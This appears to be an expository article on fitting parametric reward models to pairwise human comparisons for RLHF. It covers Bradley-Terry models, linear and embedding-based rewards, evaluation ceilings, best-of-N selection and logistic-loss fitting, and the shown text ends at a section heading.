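# Parametric Reward Models Fitted to Pairwise Human Comparisons

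## What is a parametric reward model, and why is one needed?

A reward model is a function that gives each candidate a real number, with higher numbers meaning better. A candidate can be anything someone wants to score; for a language model, it is usually a prompt together with one response. The model is *parametric* if it computes this number from a description of the candidate, using a formula with a fixed form and adjustable parameters. Developers fit the parameters to judgements by annotators, people who look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better.

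Statisticians were turning comparisons into ratings long before language models existed. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the standard method to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. A chess rating doesn't require a description of the player. The list of players is fixed and everyone on it has played somebody, so the statistician can estimate a separate number for each player. Someone who has never played has no rating and doesn't need one.

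A language model's reward has to score responses that annotators never compared, because the set of possible responses is effectively endless and most of those that need scores are new. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways the fitted reward has to generalize: from the responses that annotators compared to other responses, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population of users.

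NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, used a reward model fitted to 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 of these came from public datasets of human judgements, and the rest paired a good response from one language model with a deliberately bad one from another. The reward model's scores were then used for about 800 steps of further training, with 128 prompts per step and 8 freshly generated responses per prompt. In total, it scored roughly 800,000 responses that no person had compared.

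This use of the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The classical version also subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the original language model.

### From features to scores

What carries a judgement from a compared candidate to an uncompared one is a description in common terms. Write x(c) for the *feature vector* of candidate c, the list of numbers that describes c to the reward model. The simplest formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

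r(c) = θ·x(c) = θ₁x₁(c) + θ₂x₂(c) + … + θ_d x_d(c)

This is the *linear reward*, and θ is its vector of d weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use this set-up to study RLHF mathematically in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The *reward class* of a formula is the set of all functions it can produce as its parameters vary. The linear class contains one function for each choice of θ.

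Suppose two features describe an answer, accuracy and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 5, with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long and careful | 4 | 1 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 |
| B, in between | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 |
| C, short and sloppy | 1 | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A scores highest. If brevity also had a weight of 1, B would win with 6, against 5 for each of the others. A has one more point for accuracy than B and two fewer for brevity, so A beats B exactly when accuracy has more than twice the weight of brevity.

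Suppose two answers to another question, D and E, have features (3, 2) and (2, 4), and nobody has compared them. D's features differ from E's by the same amounts as A's differ from B's, so every linear reward puts the same gap between D and E as between A and B, here 0.5. Under a linear reward, an annotator's choice of A over B is therefore also evidence for D over E.

Sharing parameters is meant to couple the scores of different responses, but this coupling can also prevent the model from fitting people's preferences. Suppose the other question asked for a phone number, and everyone prefers the short answer, E, to D. No weights can put both A above B and E above D, so the developer would need another feature or another formula. Halpern and colleagues treat this coupling as a source of failures in its own right. In the starkest case, a fitted linear reward can rank a pair against the preference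 of every annotator.

A parametric reward model returns a score for every candidate, but the score may be inaccurate. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the preference data often made later training unstable or made it collapse, because the reward was inaccurate on them. Its 800 training steps therefore used new responses to prompts from the preference dataset, excluding mathematics and competitive programming, where answers could be checked more reliably in other ways.

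### From scores to probabilities

Annotators disagree with one another, so a reward model has to connect its scores to probabilities. The *link function* F does this: the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is F(r(a) − r(b)). F increases with the difference, and F(t) = 1 − F(−t), which makes the two probabilities for a pair add up to one. (Statisticians often give the name "link" to the inverse function, from probability to difference, and Hamilton and colleagues write the model that way round.)

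The *Bradley–Terry model* takes F to be the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b)))

For the answers in the table, the reward gap of 0.5 between A and B gives a probability of 0.62 that an annotator picks A. The gap of 1.75 between B and C gives a probability of 0.85 for B, and the gap of 2.25 between A and C gives 0.90 for A. The difference in reward is the *log-odds* of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)). Reward differences add, so the odds multiply. Odds of 1.65 to 1 for A over B and 5.75 to 1 for B over C therefore imply odds of 9.5 to 1 for A over C. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

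The logistic curve follows from an assumption about noise in the annotator's judgment. The annotator perceives each reward with a random error, as r(a) + ε_a and r(b) + ε_b, and picks whichever looks larger. Louis Thurstone proposed this model in 1927 with Gaussian errors, which give what is now called the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random quantities, give exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report an old psychological rationale for each: if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its error is close to Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of them, its error is typically close to Gumbel.

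In practice, they add, the two fitted models are usually very similar. The models' shared assumptions probably matter more than the choice between them. Both treat the errors on the two candidates as independent and equally spread, and neither formula includes anything about the annotator.

The probabilities depend only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, and a score of 3.75 means nothing by itself. To choose one set of scores among the equivalent ones, statisticians usually make the scores sum to zero or set one item's score to zero, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, instead shifted the rewards so that responses written by their own labelers had an average reward of zero (*Training language models to follow instructions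 with human feedback*, 2022).

Because the reward scale has no set zero point and no bounds, no fixed number is sure to be a low score. *Nemotron-Cascade* therefore penalised responses that mixed languages by giving them the lowest score in the current batch minus 10.

Language-model comparisons constrain the rewards even less, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, if the reward class allows it. Annotators never compared responses across prompts, so any comparability of scores across prompts comes from the formula. Scaling the weights, however, changes the predicted probabilities. If all weights were ten times as large, the gap between A and B would grow from 0.5 to 5, and the probability of choosing A would rise from 0.62 to 0.993. The size of the weights therefore reflects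 how consistent the choices are.

### Reward models built on language models

Grading 800,000 responses by hand for accuracy and brevity is impractical, so a neural network usually computes the features. In the default design, which Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer runs the prompt and response through a language model and takes the hidden state at the last token, which is the vector of numbers that the network has computed by the end of the text. A small linear layer then turns this vector into one number. In a reward model, this scalar output layer replaces the final layer that a language model normally uses to convert hidden states into predictions of the next token. The network that produces the vector is called the *encoder* (many papers say "backbone"), and the vector is an *embedding*, a feature vector that a network computes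 rather than one a person chooses.

*CRISP* (2026), a paper on cultural propriety, gives the reward as r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state of the last token. The constant b cancels in every comparison. The remaining term has the same form as the linear reward, with w as θ and h as x(c). If the developer freezes the encoder, each candidate's embedding stays fixed, fitting changes only w, and the reward is exactly linear in a few thousand features. *CRISP* instead trained the whole network along with the output layer, so the features changed as the weights were fitted, and the reward class was far larger than the linear one.

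Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a known and fixed feature function, though they acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT trained its features too. Ge and colleagues make the same assumption for their linear model, and Halpern and colleagues call it "an analytically convenient special case".

Freezing the encoder does not by itself make the reward linear. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a method for training language models against a reward, kept a small Llama encoder frozen but put a network with one hidden layer on top. This network had about a million trainable parameters, where a linear layer would have had about two thousand, and it made the reward a nonlinear function of fixed features. A theorem about linear rewards therefore applies if and only if the encoder is frozen and the output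 layer is linear. Most developers train models that don't meet both conditions, so a further argument is needed to show that anything similar happens in them.

### Two readings of disagreement

Suppose 62 percent of the judgements on A and B favour A. This share is the *pooled preference probability*. Under Bradley–Terry, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 between the rewards of A and B, regardless of why the judgements split that way.

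If annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 62 percent of comparisons, the split could be due to noise. Every annotator would then have the same underlying reward, slightly higher for A, and would pick A about 62 times in 100. Annotators would be interchangeable, and more comparisons would bring the estimate closer to the truth. But the same 62 percent appears if 62 annotators in 100 want a careful answer and would always choose A, while the other 38 want a short one and would always choose B. Then nobody has made a mistake, and there is no common reward to recover.

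The ambiguity is greater when annotators are evenly divided. Suppose half have the weights (1, 0.25) from the table and the other half have the reverse, (0.25, 1). The reversed weights give A a reward of 2, B 3.75 and C 4.25, so the two halves rank the answers in opposite orders. If everyone chooses without error, each pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random.

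The traditional justification for maximum likelihood depends on treating disagreement between people as noise. Ge and colleagues argue that this doesn't fit questions of alignment, where people can disagree because they have different values or priorities. If they are right, fitting a reward amounts to holding an election, and the result should be judged by the standards for a voting rule, such as whether it respects a preference that everybody shares. Halpern and colleagues base their whole survey on that view.

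Some evidence bears on which reading fits real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposed preferences in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted a sample of these by cause, allowing several causes per example. Verbosity was the most common, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, so the accuracy-and-brevity example is plausible. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

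This is evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but it is weaker than the percentages might suggest, because the sample was small and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. Each label on a pair also came from a different annotator, so the data cannot show whether the same person would have given the same answer the next day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have had no preference about the pair until the task required them to state one, a possibility that neither reading covers.

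Some of the disagreement never reaches the reward model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original public release of HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, leaves out the examples on which annotators disagreed most. *Nemotron-Cascade* lists a HelpSteer2 set of that size among its training data.

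## How are the features and the form of the function chosen?

Before fitting a reward model, a developer must choose which numbers, called features, describe a candidate and what formula combines them into a score. Both choices set limits that more data cannot remove. Two candidates with the same feature vector get the same score whatever the parameters are. When the feature vectors differ, the formula restricts how the difference can affect the score.

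### Hand-chosen attributes

The simplest form is a weighted sum of attributes chosen by a person, like accuracy and brevity in the earlier example. Springall introduced it into the Bradley–Terry model in 1973, according to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024). Fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. Their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also quantifies the shortage of data that makes features necessary. A public leaderboard of 130 chatbots used 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per chatbot, which is plenty to rate each one separately. Rating N responses separately takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, but preference datasets for language models typically compare each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons.

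Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used a weighted sum to learn what people want from the American system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared two hypothetical results of a national policy. Six numbers described each result:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival on the waiting list
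- the share of listed patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

The researchers scaled each number to run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning better. The six weights could not be negative and had to sum to one, which left five free parameters per participant. The researchers estimated the weights with an adaptive algorithm, not by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm repeatedly narrowed the set of weights consistent with the participant's answers so far and chose the next comparison based on that set.

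The 26 participants each answered about 40 comparisons, then 10 random ones for testing. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 percent of the test answers, or 80.0 percent excluding the cases that participants called too close to decide. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, 0.37, and distance had the smallest, 0.04.

To test whether the linear form was too simple, the researchers gave several language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best model predicted 79.2 percent of the participants' test answers, and the weighted sums predicted 82.3 percent. The difference is only four of 130 answers, so it is better evidence that the weighted sum was adequate than that it was superior. The comparison also can't reveal concerns outside the list, because participants saw only the six numbers.

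Features are optional when the candidates form a short, fixed list, as chess players do. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes earlier work on kidney exchange in which Freedman and colleagues estimated a separate Bradley–Terry score for each patient profile.

### A linear layer on a frozen embedding

For a chatbot's answers, the features usually come from a neural network. The cheapest way to use one is to freeze it and fit only the output weights:

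r(c) = w·h(c)

The function has one parameter for each entry of the embedding h(c). Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, fitted 2,048 weights on top of a two-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. For training, they paired each web caption with a copy containing a deliberate error, such as the wrong colour for a fence, so they needed no annotators.

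Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tested a linear layer trained on 500 labelled pairs. They fitted σ(w·h + b) to classify each response separately as chosen or rejected, then predicted that the response with the higher value would win. Since σ is increasing, this gives the same ranking as a linear reward. They tried three encoders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on new pairs depended far more on the dataset than on the encoder. It was about 75–80 percent on Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4, and about 58–62 percent on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

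A network computes a vector for every token at every layer, so the designer must choose how to get a response's embedding from them. The last layer is the usual choice, but it is often not the best one for an encoder that hasn't been adapted to preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif found that accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. In a four-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues gained 5.8 percentage points by using a layer six below the top. Averaging over tokens also works, but Galatolo and Beloucif had to leave out the prompt because averaging over the whole input made the chosen and rejected responses indistinguishable.

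A frozen embedding also reflects the encoder's earlier training. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped conversations from PRISM, a dataset that records its annotators' backgrounds, by the annotators' age and location. In a model with only basic pretraining, the average embeddings of chosen and rejected responses were clearly separated. In a version of the same model already aligned to other people's preferences, the gap was much smaller or absent. Features from a frozen, aligned encoder may therefore make some groups' preferences harder to fit.

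### Training the encoder as well

Most developers train the encoder together with the output layer, as in *CRISP*. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward in the same form, w·h, but the fitted parameters also include those of the encoder. The reward model in *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and fitting it to the MultiPref comparisons adjusts all of its roughly eight billion parameters.

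Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common compromise, keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Training changes only B and A. If W is square with 4,096 rows and the rank is 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A developer can also freeze some layers entirely. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) combined both methods on encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters. On reasoning data, a variant of LoRA did better than unrestricted training.

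Three studies compare a frozen and a trained encoder on the same training pairs. The most direct comparison is in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which used a two-billion-parameter encoder and up to 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study | Training pairs | Test set | Frozen | Trained |
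|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 | HH-RLHF | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 | UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 | Nectar | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 15,000 | Multimodal RewardBench | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 |

With 500 pairs, neither approach wins consistently. With tens of thousands, training the encoder is clearly better, and ten times as much data helped only the trained one. Yang and colleagues put a nonlinear output network on the frozen encoder, so the linear form can't be what held it back. More likely, the fixed features lacked the relevant information or stored it in a form that was hard to extract. (The "trained" entries for Galatolo and Beloucif used LoRA.)

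The labels also matter. The 15,000 pairs in the table came from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI feedback on image descriptions. When Li and colleagues instead fitted the frozen version to 15,000 pairs with planted errors, it reached 68.2 percent, almost matching the trained encoder's result on RLAIF-V. The planted error is almost the only difference between an edited caption and the original, which probably makes the relevant direction in the embedding easier to find.

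Training the encoder can also distort useful features, because the output layer starts with random weights and the encoder adjusts to suit them. Yang and colleagues reduced this distortion by also training the model to keep generating text well from the same hidden states. With 400,000 pairs, this raised accuracy only from 72.1 to 73.2 percent on Unified-Feedback, but from 73.4 to 79.8 percent on HHH-Alignment, a test set with different prompts and responses.

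### Scores for named qualities

A single score doesn't show why one response beat another. Some developers therefore fit a separate linear layer, or probe, for each of several named qualities and combine the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, use five qualities: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context and tone. They first adapted an encoder to 95,017 preference pairs with LoRA and the Bradley–Terry model, and then froze it. Each probe gives a score between 1 and 5, and the reward is the average:

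s_k(c) = 1 + 4σ(w_k·z(c) + b_k), r(c) = (s₁(c) + … + s₅(c))/5

The vector z joins hidden states from six layers. It has 30,720 entries for the smaller encoder, with four billion parameters, which makes 153,605 fitted numbers across the five probes. Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, supplied the target scores for 18,800 responses. Each probe thus has more parameters than there were responses to fit it to, so the researchers shrank the weights and stopped the fitting early. (Penalties that set most weights to exactly zero are another option, which the next section covers.)

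Without the function σ, averaging five probes would be equivalent to using one, because the average of five weighted sums of the same features is also a weighted sum of those features. The σ makes the reward somewhat nonlinear, but the difference in scores was small. Over four benchmarks, a single probe fitted to the average target scored 65.9 percent and the five probes scored 66.0 percent. With the eight-billion-parameter encoder, the single probe scored 67.0 percent and the five probes scored 68.1 percent.

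The scores from the two teacher language models mattered more. The ordinary reward model from the first stage, with its LoRA-adapted encoder, reached 61.3 percent with the smaller encoder, while probes on an encoder that had not been trained on preference pairs reached 64.7 percent. A score from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities contains much more information than a single choice between two responses. But the probes predict how the language models would score a response, so they reflect people's preferences only indirectly. On 1,000 pairs judged by professional teachers, the full system agreed with their judgments 61.5 percent of the time with the smaller encoder and 64.4 percent with the larger.

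Wang and colleagues also checked whether the probes measure the qualities they are named for. They had a language model damage 200 good responses in one quality at a time, and people corrected the edits. For every quality, the matching probe's score fell the most on average, but the probes didn't fully separate the qualities. Edits that hurt clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86.

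An equal average gives the attributes the same weights for every prompt. ArmoRM, an earlier model with 19 attributes, uses a gating network that sets each attribute's weight according to the prompt. For example, brevity could get more weight when someone asks for a phone number.

### Interaction terms

A developer can get a similar effect without a gating network by multiplying features together. In the earlier phone-number case, everyone prefers E, with features (2, 4), to D, with features (3, 2), but A should still beat B on the other question. Let p be 1 if the question asks for a single fact and 0 otherwise. The developer can add the product of p and brevity as a feature. Adding p alone would change nothing, because both responses answer the same question and p cancels in the difference between their rewards. If the product has a weight of 1, and accuracy and brevity keep their weights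 of 1 and 0.25, D scores 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 and E scores 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. A and B keep their scores of 4.25 and 3.75 because p is 0 for their question, so both preferences now fit. The reward is still linear, but in a longer list of features. Adding every product of two or more features leads to polynomial rewards, whose drawbacks are covered in a later section.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combined an embedding h with a vector f of four hand-made features: the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and the similarity of the response to the prompt. Their formula is

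r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊗ f)

where h ⊗ f lists every product of an entry of h with an entry of f. For an embedding of d numbers, this gives 5d + 4 weights, or 5,124 if d is 1,024. They also adapted the encoder with LoRA, so the reward isn't linear in fixed features.

On HH-RLHF, adding all four features raised the accuracy of the best of their ten encoders from 72 to 83 percent. Adding toxicity alone raised it to 78 percent, and adding the refusal indicator alone raised it to 74. Because they added whole features one at a time, these figures don't separate the contribution of the products from that of the plain features. The size of the gain is surprising, since an encoder adapted to the text should be able to learn a good deal about toxicity and length by itself.

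### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

All these comparisons use held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher score. It is easy to measure and interpret, but it ignores the size of the gap in reward, so reversing two nearly equal candidates counts as much as a gross mistake. In the heart transplant study, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 91.2 percent when Zilberstein and colleagues stopped counting reversals of at most 0.1 in predicted utility as errors, so most of the errors were between candidates that the fitted weights rated about equally.

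A reward model can also reach high accuracy through a shortcut, such as response length. Li and colleagues found that length largely decided the results in the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench. With the same training recipe, their reward model scored 99.8 percent there with the two-billion-parameter encoder and 18.7 percent with the eight-billion-parameter one. The smaller model tended to give longer responses lower rewards, and the larger model tended to give them higher ones, so we can learn little about safety from either score.

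One remedy is to test each quality separately. Huo and colleagues freeze a finished reward model and fit a small classifier to its embeddings for each of six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. On this test, which has two possible answers, UltraRM-13B scored 90.9 percent for coherence but only 54.5 percent for harmlessness. They found that results on the benchmark correlate strongly with how well language models perform after training on the reward. Still, the test shows only that the embedding contains information about a quality, and the output weights may ignore that information.

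The best accuracy a reward model could reach can be higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63 percent between annotators on HH-RLHF, and conclude from it that their probe, at 58–62 percent accuracy, is close to the ceiling. If a share q of annotators, at least half, would pick the more popular response in a pair, a perfect reward model matches a random annotator with probability q, because it always ranks the popular response higher. Two random annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is lower than q unless q is ½ or 1.

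If q is the same for every pair, 63 percent agreement means q is about 0.755, so the ceiling is 75.5 percent. At the other extreme, annotators might be unanimous on 26 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement is then 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 0.63, and the ceiling is also 63 percent. Every other pattern gives a ceiling between these two values. The probe is therefore near the limit only if annotators are split almost evenly on most pairs.

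There is some evidence that it isn't. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66 percent for a linear reward on the same dataset, compared with 62 percent for a fully trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The 83 percent of Oprea and Bâra is harder to explain because it exceeds even the higher ceiling. For a reward model to predict single judgements that well, annotators would have to agree at least 72 percent of the time. Either the agreement figure doesn't describe these test pairs, or the model relied on something in the data other than annotators' shared preferences.

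### Accuracy on shifted data

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, but the reward may later be used on quite different prompts and responses. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, therefore trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as other helpfulness datasets. A small model labelled the training pairs, and the researchers wanted to know how far a larger model trained on those labels would surpass it.

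Accuracy gains on the training dataset often didn't carry over to other datasets. After standard training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, a larger Qwen model was 1.48 points more accurate than its small teacher on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset, RAIL. The researchers' own method, which keeps the hidden states close to their original values, transferred better overall, but not always. After training on HelpSteer3 with this method, the larger Qwen model was 0.33 points more accurate than its teacher on that dataset, but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The training labels came from a model, so these numbers may not apply to rewards fitted directly to human judgements.

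When a reward model performs worse on shifted data, the drop alone is not enough to identify the cause. The model may have relied on features that happened to work in the first dataset, or the second group of annotators may have followed different instructions or had different preferences.

A good test result can also mislead if the test data overlaps with the training data. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V. On those pairs, fully trained models whose training data included RLAIF-V scored about 80 percent, compared with 60–64 percent for models trained without it. They had no advantage on the remaining pairs.

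### Selecting the best of N samples

A more direct test is to use the reward for its intended purpose. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model, usually called the *policy*, generates N responses to a prompt. The reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the researcher grades that response by an independent standard.

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still select a bad response. If it ranks 16 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one on top, it gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, or 87.5 percent, but selects the worst response. Benchmarks also tend to contain responses from several models, whereas selection compares samples from a single policy, which may differ from each other in other ways than responses from separate models do.

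Li and colleagues ran this test with 16 samples for each of 2,500 prompts and found that benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a reward model improved the selection. On hard questions where the policy's most common answer was often wrong, the reward model with the smaller encoder beat a majority vote by 10.8 points and the one with the larger encoder beat it by 7.2, although the larger one had scored higher on the benchmark. Ranking the samples by the probability a language model assigned them, without any reward training, gained 9.2 points. On two standard question sets where the most common answer was usually right, a majority vote did better than the reward model.

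They then refitted the output weights to 3,462 pairs of the policy's own responses, which automatic checks had labelled as right or wrong. Selecting captions with the new weights lowered the rate of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points, compared with the policy's default captions. Selecting with the earlier weights had brought no such improvement. But the refitted model scored 61.5 percent on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9 and 68.2 percent of the two earlier models.

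Best-of-N selection needs a reliable way to grade the selected responses, which developers often lack. In the captioning test, the same automatic check supplied both the training labels and the final grade, so the selected captions mentioned fewer objects that were absent from the image but were not necessarily better. The result also depends on the policy and on N. Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards responses that would almost never appear among 16 samples from the original model, and a reward that picks well from those samples may still misjudge the new responses.

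## How are the parameters fitted to the comparisons?

Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood. This is well understood for a linear reward, and an example with two weights can show most of what can go wrong.

### The logistic loss

Suppose there are n comparisons. Let z_i be the feature vector of the response that won comparison i, minus the feature vector of the response that lost. With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry probability of this outcome is σ(θ·z_i). If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these n numbers. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and dividing by n gives the *logistic loss*:

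L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−θ·z_i))

Maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing this loss. Lambert gives the same loss for reward models built on language models, with r(winner) − r(loser) in place of θ·z_i. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the winner's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

Write p_i for σ(θ·z_i), the probability the model gives to the choice that the annotator actually made. The gradient is

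∇L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ (1 − p_i) z_i

Gradient descent therefore moves the weights in the direction of each z_i, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option that was not chosen. A pair whose choice the model already predicts correctly with 99 percent confidence has almost no effect.

The second derivative is a matrix with one row and one column per feature:

∇²L(θ) = (1/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ

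The curvature of the loss in any direction v is then (1/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(v·z_i)², which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not a global minimum.

With a neural network, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex, because the reward is a nonlinear function of the parameters. A small example is the reward r = a·b·x, with parameters a and b and one feature x, fitted to a single comparison in which the winner's x is higher by 1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−ab)), which is 0.31 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 0.69 at the midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimize the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear, but training may not find them.

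### An example with two weights

Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers that differ in accuracy and brevity, making ten comparisons for each of three kinds of difference. A win means they chose the first answer in the pair.

| First answer minus second (accuracy, brevity) | Wins out of 10 | Fitted reward gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
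| (1, −1) | 5 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

With both weights at zero, the model predicts five wins in every row. The actual wins exceed this by 3, 1 and 0, so gradient descent starts in the direction (3, 1). Newton's method, which also uses the second derivative, moves to (0.93, 0.67) in its first step. Its second step reaches θ ≈ (0.99, 0.71), which is the minimum to two decimal places.

No weights match all three observed rates. Eight wins in ten require a gap of ln 4 = 1.39, so θ₁ would have to be 1.39. Six wins require θ₂ = ln 1.5 = 0.41. The gap in the last row would then be 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, which predicts 7.3 wins, but there were 5. The best fit predicts 7.3, 6.7 and 5.7 wins, so it is off by 0.7 wins in each row.

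This mismatch is unremarkable with so few comparisons, because if the linear model were true, chance would produce one at least this large about 40 percent of the time. The second derivative also gives the standard errors of the weights, which are about 0.56 and 0.55, so the data barely establish that brevity counts in an answer's favour. With 1,000 comparisons per row and the same win rates, the fitted weights would be the same and the standard errors a tenth as large. Chance could then no longer plausibly explain the mismatch, and the fit would be only a projection of the real preferences onto the linear class.

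### Separable data

Suppose the only data were ten pairs of the first kind, and the more accurate answer won all ten. The loss would be ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)), which keeps falling as θ₁ grows, so no finite weight minimizes it. The same happens whenever some weight vector ranks every compared pair the way the annotator did, because doubling that vector lowers the loss on every pair. Such data are called *separable*.

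Chess ratings have the same problem, since an undefeated player's rating goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues give the condition for avoiding this, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite ratings exist if and only if, for every split of the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

Separable data are common with embeddings. If the n difference vectors are linearly independent, some weights reproduce all n choices, whatever they were. A linear layer on an embedding with 2,048 entries can therefore usually fit 500 comparisons perfectly, even if the annotators chose at random. Gradient descent on such data keeps lengthening the weight vector, while its direction converges to the one that leaves the widest margin between winners and losers. The predicted probability of each observed choice approaches 1.

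One remedy is to stop gradient descent early. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study data generated by a logistic model with noisy choices, with more features than observations. They prove that gradient descent, stopped at the right time, gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If it runs to convergence, the loss on new data is unbounded and the probabilities stay wrong. Fitting the training data perfectly can also make the ranking worse. For a broad class of these problems, any method that does so needs exponentially many samples to classify new cases well, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

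The right stopping time in these proofs depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Developers can instead stop when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise.

The other common remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, usually proportional to their squared length (an ℓ2 or ridge penalty). For the ten pairs that the more accurate answer always won, adding θ₁²/2 to the summed loss gives θ₁ = 1.63 and a predicted win rate of 0.84. With 100 wins out of 100, the same penalty gives θ₁ = 3.36 and a predicted win rate of 0.97, because the penalty has less effect as comparisons accumulate. Adding the penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weight comes from a normal distribution centered at zero.

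Wu and colleagues also show that, for smooth convex losses in general, each stopping time can be matched with a penalty so that the two resulting weight vectors are similar. The ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. The two remedies are therefore related, but a developer can't assume that they give the same reward.

### Directions that nobody compared

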